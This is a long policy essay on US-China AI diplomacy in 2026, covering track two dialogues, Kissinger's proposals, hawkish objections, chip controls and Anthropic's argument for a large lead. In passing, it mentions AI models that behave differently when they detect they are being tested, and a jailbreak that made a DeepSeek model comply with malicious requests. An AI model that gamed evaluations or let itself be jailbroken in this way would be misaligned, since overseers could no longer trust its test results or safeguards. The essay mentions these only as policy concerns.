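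The talks could probably have restarted without unofficial contacts, though this is harder to judge. Bessent and He Lifeng were already negotiating, and Trump was already going to Beijing. Unofficial intermediaries are most useful when governments are not speaking, as when the two militaries were out of contact in the summer of 2023. In 2026 the presidents met three times in about six months and expected to meet again in Miami in December.

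The better case for the unofficial channel is that the subjects of the official talks resembled those it had proposed. On May 12, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS published a list of narrow subjects on which the two countries could work together: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, scenario exercises, discussion of terminology and risk frameworks, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. The September summit produced the incident channel. In November, Bessent said that he wanted exchanges on testing models. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, put the definition of a serious risk first on its list of likely subjects for November, in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Of Xiao's proposals, only the scenario exercises have not come up publicly.

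This is a closer match than anything Kissinger's associates can point to. It still doesn't show influence, because the senior American official had described the incident channel to reporters two days before Xiao's article appeared. Xi and Wang Yi had also seemed serious about such a channel at Woodside in 2023. Xiao could have been explaining what she knew officials were considering, which is a normal job for a Chinese think tank. She may also have helped persuade them earlier, in private. Even if the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue prepared the ground for Geneva, as claimed, that is little evidence about 2026.

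Yuyuan Tantian says it talked to core participants in the track two dialogues and to organizations that shuttle between the two countries, and that they thought cooperation was more likely than they had a few months before. So people close to the Chinese government considered them worth consulting about the agenda. The account of these conversations appeared in early October, after the presidents had already agreed to talk.

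There is even less evidence that other visitors mattered. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank that has worked on crisis hotlines between nuclear powers, sent a group to China in the spring. Given that work, the trip could conceivably have contributed to the incident channel, but nobody in government seems to have traced the channel to it. Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican close to Trump, also led a delegation to China. Unlike most track two delegates, he could report directly to the president, but he was a senator, not a private citizen, so we can learn little from his access about the value of retired statesmen. The August track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing was well timed to affect the September session, but the timing is the only evidence that it did.

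Of Kissinger's associates, Mundie came closest to influencing the talks. In Friedman's column the week before the summit, he argued that the two countries should keep powerful hacking tools away from small groups, which is nearly the same as Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors. But the two governments had already begun their quiet discussions by then. No public account describes Schmidt or Allison carrying messages on AI between the governments that spring.

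Even scholars at Brookings, which has its own unofficial dialogue, treat the official track as the one that matters. At an event there in October, Kyle Chan said it mattered to have "that kind of green light from the top in China," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without such approval, Chinese experts can discuss AI with Americans, but Chinese ministries will not act on the result.

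### How much of Kissinger's list did the two governments adopt?

Three of the four proposals below come from Kissinger and Allison's October 2023 article. The fourth, on non-state actors, comes from *The Age of AI*, though the 2023 article touched on it.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation between the two presidents about AI's dangers | Partly adopted | Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings; neither has described a real exchange of fears |
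| Keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors | Partly adopted | A stated American aim since May; no agreed measures |
| Joint advisory group of scientists | Absent | Trade officials lead the talks |
| International agency for AI | Absent | Trump rejected global regulation |

The first proposal could count as fully adopted, since the presidents did talk. But Kissinger wanted each to say how he personally assessed the risks. Trump's account of the May conversation is mainly about who was winning. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control comes closest to what Kissinger wanted.

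The second, keeping powerful models from criminals, has moved furthest because both governments want it, each for its own reasons. It also has the biggest gap, because companies in both countries release open models. A promise to keep powerful models from criminals would eventually have to cover what companies may release. Abiri argued in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Kissinger and Allison had also proposed tests before release, but only as an American rule.

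The advisory group would not be difficult to set up, and it is a pity that it does not exist. Scientists could work together on the dialogue's open questions, such as what counts as an incident and how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave the testing problem as an example at the Brookings event, and said that such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. The unofficial groups already include suitable people, but they lack the appointment by the two presidents that was the point of Kissinger's proposal.

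The agency looks further off than it did in 2023. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. China still wants a larger role for other countries, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that AI governance could not become a closed club of a few powers. That objection also applies to Kissinger's approach, since he wanted Washington and Beijing to settle matters first. At Brookings, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not the right framework for AI at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

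## How did China hawks judge this route?

Most China hawks paid little attention to Kissinger's AI effort. They had criticized his record on China for years, and some did so again when he went to Beijing in July 2023, but no prominent hawk seems to have attacked his plan for AI talks. The hawks who wrote about AI diplomacy in 2026 focused mostly on official talks, which several accepted as long as Washington kept up the pressure on chips. Their case against private intermediaries comes mainly from older arguments about Kissinger, his consulting business and the way the Communist Party treats its foreign friends.

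### No talks, official talks, or private talks as well

Few hawks say publicly that the United States should never discuss AI with China. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks and that they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race, but he named none of them. Four months later, the newspaper's *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reported that Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate at all, and that anonymous top officials doubted anyone could enforce or verify an agreement.

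Among named critics, Mike Gallagher and Matt Pottinger come closest to rejecting talks. Gallagher, a Republican, was the first chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In a 2024 essay, quoted in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, they accused the Biden administration of putting a short-term thaw with China's leaders ahead of long-term victory over their strategy. The essay was about Biden's diplomacy in general, not AI. Guest and Williams also cite Pottinger and the committee's Republicans for the complaint that Washington has to make concessions to get a dialogue.

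Other hawks accept official talks on narrow terms. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith, and he wanted a limited dialogue together with "maximum pressure" on export controls. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything."

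Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, was more hopeful. In an op-ed for Townhall (2026), a conservative website, he asked Trump and Xi for one sentence acknowledging shared AI risk and a designated official on each side to work out the rest. He thought the 2024 Geneva talks had produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then, and that it now had some. All three were writing about talks between governments, but Beall also mentioned Chinese officials he had met, many of whom understood that an AI threat from a Chinese company endangered Beijing as well. Unless he met them while he was at the Pentagon, he was doing roughly what a track two delegate does.

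A few advocates of strict chip controls also support unofficial exchange. Schmidt campaigned for the controls and kept visiting China. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), the AI company Anthropic asked Washington to tighten the controls and also supported safety dialogue "with AI experts in China, when possible." Scott Singer, who is less hawkish, opposes trading chips for safety promises and runs track two dialogues.

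### Kissinger's China record and his AI plan

Critics have written at length about Kissinger's dealings with China. One of the harshest accounts, *America Second* by Isaac Stone Fish, a former journalist in Beijing, came out in February 2022, when Kissinger had only just begun to call for AI talks. When Kissinger went to Beijing the following year, Chinese media covered the subject in half a sentence, which left his critics nothing to attack. He and Allison published their plan that October, and Kissinger died six weeks later.

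Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who is not a China hawk, seems in hindsight to have come closest to criticizing the plan. In a column circulated by Foreign Policy (2023) just after the trip, he wrote that Kissinger went to Beijing to stay relevant, and he expected a prime-time television interview and a high-profile magazine essay to follow. The *Foreign Affairs* article appeared less than three months later, but Drezner had not mentioned AI and had expected an essay about how Kissinger would run American foreign policy.

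Allison did not name the strategists who, he said, dismissed AI talks with China. Reiss doubted that the proposals in *Genesis* would work but did not question whether private citizens should be making them. There is therefore very little direct criticism of Kissinger's AI effort, and most of it did not come from identifiable hawks. Many hawks probably didn't think a centenarian's proposal needed an answer, so the lack of criticism is not a sign that they approved.

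### Did Beijing use Kissinger to snub officials?

On the day Xi received Kissinger in July 2023, Gordon Chang, a lawyer and commentator who has long predicted the collapse of Communist rule in China, posted that Xi's words suggested Xi thought Kissinger had advanced China's interests over America's. Townhall (2023) ran the post in an article that contrasted Kissinger's welcome with the "cold shoulder" Blinken had received.

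No member of the House China committee seems to have criticized the trip in public. The committee was focused that month on companies doing business in China. Five days before Kissinger met the defense minister, Gallagher held a hearing on the dangers they faced after police raids on American firms, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Golden Blindfolds Need to Come Off* (2023).

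Chang's post is a charge of disloyalty, but its evidence is weak because Xi had every reason to flatter a useful guest. The better argument is that Beijing loses little by refusing to see American officials if it can still receive famous Americans. Li Shangfu refused formal talks with Lloyd Austin but then met Kissinger, which even the White House called unfortunate. Drezner explained that Beijing could use the meeting to suggest that relations would improve if Washington went back to the policies of Kissinger's time. It could also show that it preferred to deal with one trusted American, as it had with Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson under George W. Bush and with Thomas Donilon under Obama.

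Kissinger's defenders could answer that he had told the administration in advance and that officials looked forward to a briefing. Drezner thought the visit would not "matter a whit" anyway, because both parties in Washington had turned against China. He was right about the next few weeks, when Beijing got favorable publicity but no change in policy.

The objection hardly applies to AI. Nobody had yet arranged official AI talks in July 2023, so Beijing was not refusing them, and it agreed to them that November. When the CPIFA dialogue met in February 2025, the American government was the reluctant one. Hawks would have a stronger case if China cancelled a session of the new official dialogue but kept receiving Schmidt or Mundie.

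### Kissinger Associates and the charge of elite capture

Stone Fish made the fullest accusation of elite capture against Kissinger. The term describes a foreign government winning influence by giving prominent people access, status or business. According to Axios' *New book casts Henry Kissinger as "agent of Chinese influence"* (2022), Stone Fish accused Kissinger of helping companies enter the Chinese market by pressing behind the scenes for better relations. He wrote that this often meant Washington relaxed its demands on human rights. Kissinger's representative did not respond to Axios.

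Stone Fish's *How Kissinger became an asset of China* begins in 1971, with Premier Zhou Enlai's long conversations with Kissinger. Stone Fish quotes a formerly classified study by Richard Solomon, later an assistant secretary of state, who described Kissinger's memoirs as full of "almost awestruck recollections" of his hosts' tours and banquets. Kissinger founded his consulting firm, Kissinger Associates, in 1982. Stone Fish writes that Kissinger later argued for a milder American response to the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and reportedly persuaded Trump not to meet the Dalai Lama. Kissinger also sat on the international advisory council of the state-owned China Development Bank, according to Kirkus Reviews' *America Second*.

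Stone Fish argues that the Party treats friendship as part of intelligence work, though he does not claim that Kissinger was a spy in the usual sense. He traces this use of friendship to Zhou, who founded the Party's first intelligence unit. In his account, the Party expects foreign friends to praise its policies and keep their criticism to themselves, and the best of them never realize what they have agreed to. He told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that Beijing is very good at offering such people psychological as well as financial rewards.

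Stone Fish's theory is almost impossible to disprove. If someone can be an agent without knowing it, his sincerity doesn't clear him, and any friendly remark can count against him. The order of events is also a problem for the theory, because Kissinger favored good relations with Beijing for a decade before he had clients to please. He may have gone into consulting because of his views and contacts, rather than forming his views to suit his clients. Stone Fish runs a firm that studies companies' exposure to China, so he has a commercial interest in people worrying about it, though a much smaller one than Kissinger had in good relations.

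Drezner's account could be true even if Beijing recruited no one. Kissinger sold clients his access to people in power in Washington and Beijing. A meeting with Xi was good advertising, and a hawkish turn in American policy threatened the business. Kissinger could have answered this criticism by naming his clients, but he never did. In 2002 he gave up the chairmanship of the commission on the September 11 attacks rather than name them.

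Kissinger's October 2023 plan did not seek relief from the chip controls or play down the danger from Chinese AI, as one would expect if he had been serving Chinese interests or those of clients who sold to China. It left out the controls and included a request that Xi explain how he was keeping Chinese companies from exporting the risks. But Kissinger repeatedly said that no country would accept another's monopoly in a major technology. That may well be true, but it suited both Beijing and American companies that wanted to sell there, so hawks had some reason to discount it when it came from him.

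The known conflicts of interest among Kissinger's successors mainly involve American AI companies, which is a different concern from the one Stone Fish raised.

### Do safety talks turn into talks about chips?

McGuire's distrust rests on more evidence than the other objections. In Geneva the Chinese delegates turned from AI risks to export controls, and the officials Beall met also complained about the controls. Chinese scholars openly link the two issues. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. On that view, Washington would show it is sincere about safety by selling China more chips.

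The R Street Institute also worries about whether China would comply with an AI treaty after signing it. It compares such a treaty with the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars, and with the ban on biological weapons. When nobody can detect cheating, the country that keeps its word falls behind. Naval inspectors could at least measure a ship's tonnage, but AI has no equivalent measure.

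The record since May 2026 is less clear. Chip controls were "notably absent" from the Beijing summit, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), partly because China was making more of its own chips and was in less of a hurry for relief. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* cites the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the controls were not discussed. Trump first told reporters that the subject hadn't come up, then said it had and "something could happen on that."

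According to the Fudan center, Reuters reported during the summit that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000. A hawk could see this as a concession made in exchange for the talks. But Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. The Fudan center said China objected to American conditions, which required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and so raised fears of tampering. In June the administration blocked sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad. It tightened the rules again just before the Shenzhen meeting in November, and the two governments kept talking.

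McGuire's objection fits Geneva well but 2026 less well. Beijing may be waiting to ask for relief until Washington wants something specific from it.

Other critics think the hawks have the relationship between chip controls and safety backward. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if chips become a way to check how countries use AI. Presumably he means that if China had to build all its own chips, none would have American monitoring features. He concedes that the controls might still be justified. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby went further after visiting China, writing that the controls had failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. He discussed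 this view with The Wire China.

These arguments mainly concern official talks. Kissinger could not relax export controls, and Mundie can't either. At worst, a private American might repeat Beijing's complaints to people who can, but there is no sign that track two talks have weakened the controls. Private meetings might even help, because Chinese experts can complain about the controls there without using up the only official session in two years.

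### Who learns more in the room?

Hawks also object that Chinese participants speak for the party-state, so Americans give away information and hear only official positions in return. Stone Fish writes that Beijing relies on Chinese and foreign academics, businesspeople and nonprofit employees to help with its intelligence goals. He says American agencies have had such helpers too, but in China "these links are the rule, not the exception."

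Kissinger's meeting with Wang Yi fits the description. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report with what Wang had told him, and Wang had published his own account of the conversation before Kissinger left Beijing.

Guest and Williams, who favor track two, explain how the disclosures they worry about could happen. A participant might share information on purpose, to build trust, or let it slip while discussing where companies are investing in research. A rival could then work around an American strength or attack a weakness, such as unreliable AI in the power grid. It might also become bolder because it was more certain of what it faced. They mention that delegates may become easier targets for espionage, but leave that problem to others.

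Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models with conflicting results on whether such leaks would also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. In the earlier one, developers take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. In the later one, this happens only when a small lead makes a developer much more likely to win. Both models treat developers as perfectly calculating, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

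Guest and Williams recommend choosing subjects carefully. In their view, experts can safely compare how companies assess risks before a release, how outside auditors work or which limits no developer should cross. They should discuss only technical methods that make a system safer without making it much more capable, such as ways to detect abnormal behavior. Singer proposes a similar limit for official talks. The two sides could compare how they organize teams that try to make a model misbehave, but they should not explain the prompts that extract sensitive data or share specialist knowledge of biology.

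Two regular members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue answered the skeptics on a podcast in July 2026. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, said he had heard doubts about track two diplomacy both inside and outside government. R. David Edelman, another former official, replied that private experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability." He said officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on others for them. He argued that a private group might have better ideas than governments, but did not claim it could have better access.

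Hass also called Biden's one round of AI talks with China "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. That is a reason to want private groups to help prepare, though his own group didn't prevent the problems in this round.

The Tsinghua side made its case in CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast in which Xiao Qian and guests from Tongji University, Fudan University and Alibaba discussed whether track two is "merely talking." They talked about the value of shared terminology and of hearing from people who build AI systems, and the program notes suggest that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. All the speakers had long experience of these dialogues, and none was a skeptic who would have asked how often Chinese delegates can contradict their government.

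Chinese delegates probably don't often speak freely in these meetings, since most of them can't criticize their president in the room as American delegates can. But the Americans still learn from the exchange. Those who met in Thailand in 2024 learned that their counterparts preferred broad principles to hard cases, which was useful to know before an official negotiation. Chinese delegates may report everything to their government, but track two is partly meant for that.

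The risk of leaking technical secrets depends more on who attends the talks than on how candid they are. Kissinger wanted engineers from the leading companies on his advisory group, and they know far more of these secrets than an elder statesman does. By the hawks' own reasoning, his plan was therefore riskier than his trips to Beijing.

### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Some hawkish arguments come from people who worry about AI safety as much as Kissinger did. In a paper published on May 14, 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers kept up with American ones only by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the answers of American models. If Washington stopped this, it wrote, the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

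Anthropic thinks a close race would make everyone less careful, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

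The paper has only a few sentences on talks with China. Anthropic says that the risks of advanced AI require engagement between the two countries, and that the prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage. It doesn't specify whether the talks should be official or private, though the term "AI experts" suggests people outside government. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), reporters for Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, complained that the company had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Anthropic had recommended both, but with more emphasis on the tougher measures.

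Ding was not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he noted that research on the question is mixed. He also pointed out that many of the people best qualified to criticize the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, later joined the company. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants Washington to hold back, so its advice suits its business. That does not make the advice wrong, and Kissinger and Allison also wanted to negotiate while America was ahead. But they wanted to negotiate before the lead disappeared, while Anthropic wants to enlarge it first, and a company or government that is enlarging its lead can always find a reason to put off talks.

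Two specialists quoted by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 disagreed about whether falling behind in AI made Beijing more willing to negotiate. Daniel Remler, who had been in Geneva, called it "a huge leap" to think Beijing would want a negotiated solution, particularly when it believed it was behind. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought China was becoming more open to an agreement as it fell behind. He noted that Xi had mentioned loss of control in a July speech and that Chinese officials were closely watching accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. China's spy chief had just published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control, and an American official said the warning matched the private thinking of Xi's government.

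About a week later, the two countries agreed to set up the incident channel, which supports Chan's view on talks. Remler's doubt was about binding limits, which Beijing has not accepted. It is unclear whether the American lead changed Chinese minds. The accidents at American companies explain the change at least as well, and they would have alarmed Beijing whichever country was ahead.

### What changed when a Republican president opened talks?

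Republican hawks criticized talks with China less once Trump was holding them, but they did not soften on chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Select* (2023), a newsletter from the week of Biden's summit at Woodside, called Xi a "communist dictator" and reported that Gallagher had gone to San Francisco to meet Chinese dissidents. Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, was milder before Trump's trip to Beijing. In TSPR's *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China* (2026), a radio interview, he did not oppose talks, but said Washington needed to build trust by checking whether China had kept past agreements.

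A few weeks later, Moolenaar praised the administration for blocking chip sales to Chinese companies abroad and promoted his own bill to tighten the controls, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). When an interviewer asked Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, how to approach AI talks with China, he immediately brought up chips. He said the United States doesn't sell military technology to its rivals because it wants to stay ahead, and that he saw AI "in the exact same way," according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio, a hawk inside the administration, accepted that Trump would sell China some chips but said it would be "dumb" to sell it the most advanced technology.

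Democrats took up some of the criticism. Ro Khanna and his fellow Democrats on the House Select Committee complained before the May summit that the administration had not consulted Congress about what it might give up (*Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing*, 2026). In September Senator Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store," while the Republican Steve Daines praised the summit and said that America had to keep its lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Wyden was talking about trade and his fellow Democrat Jeff Merkley about China's harassment of its critics abroad, and neither seems to have objected to discussing AI.

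It is unclear whether any individual hawk changed his mind. Gallagher had left Congress by 2026, so the committee's milder tone may partly reflect the change of chairman. Republicans also had an obvious reason not to attack their own president. McGuire and the R Street Institute argued about the terms of talks that Trump had already decided to hold. Hawks who dislike those terms can press an administration of their own party to change them, but they would have no such influence over Mundie or Schmidt.
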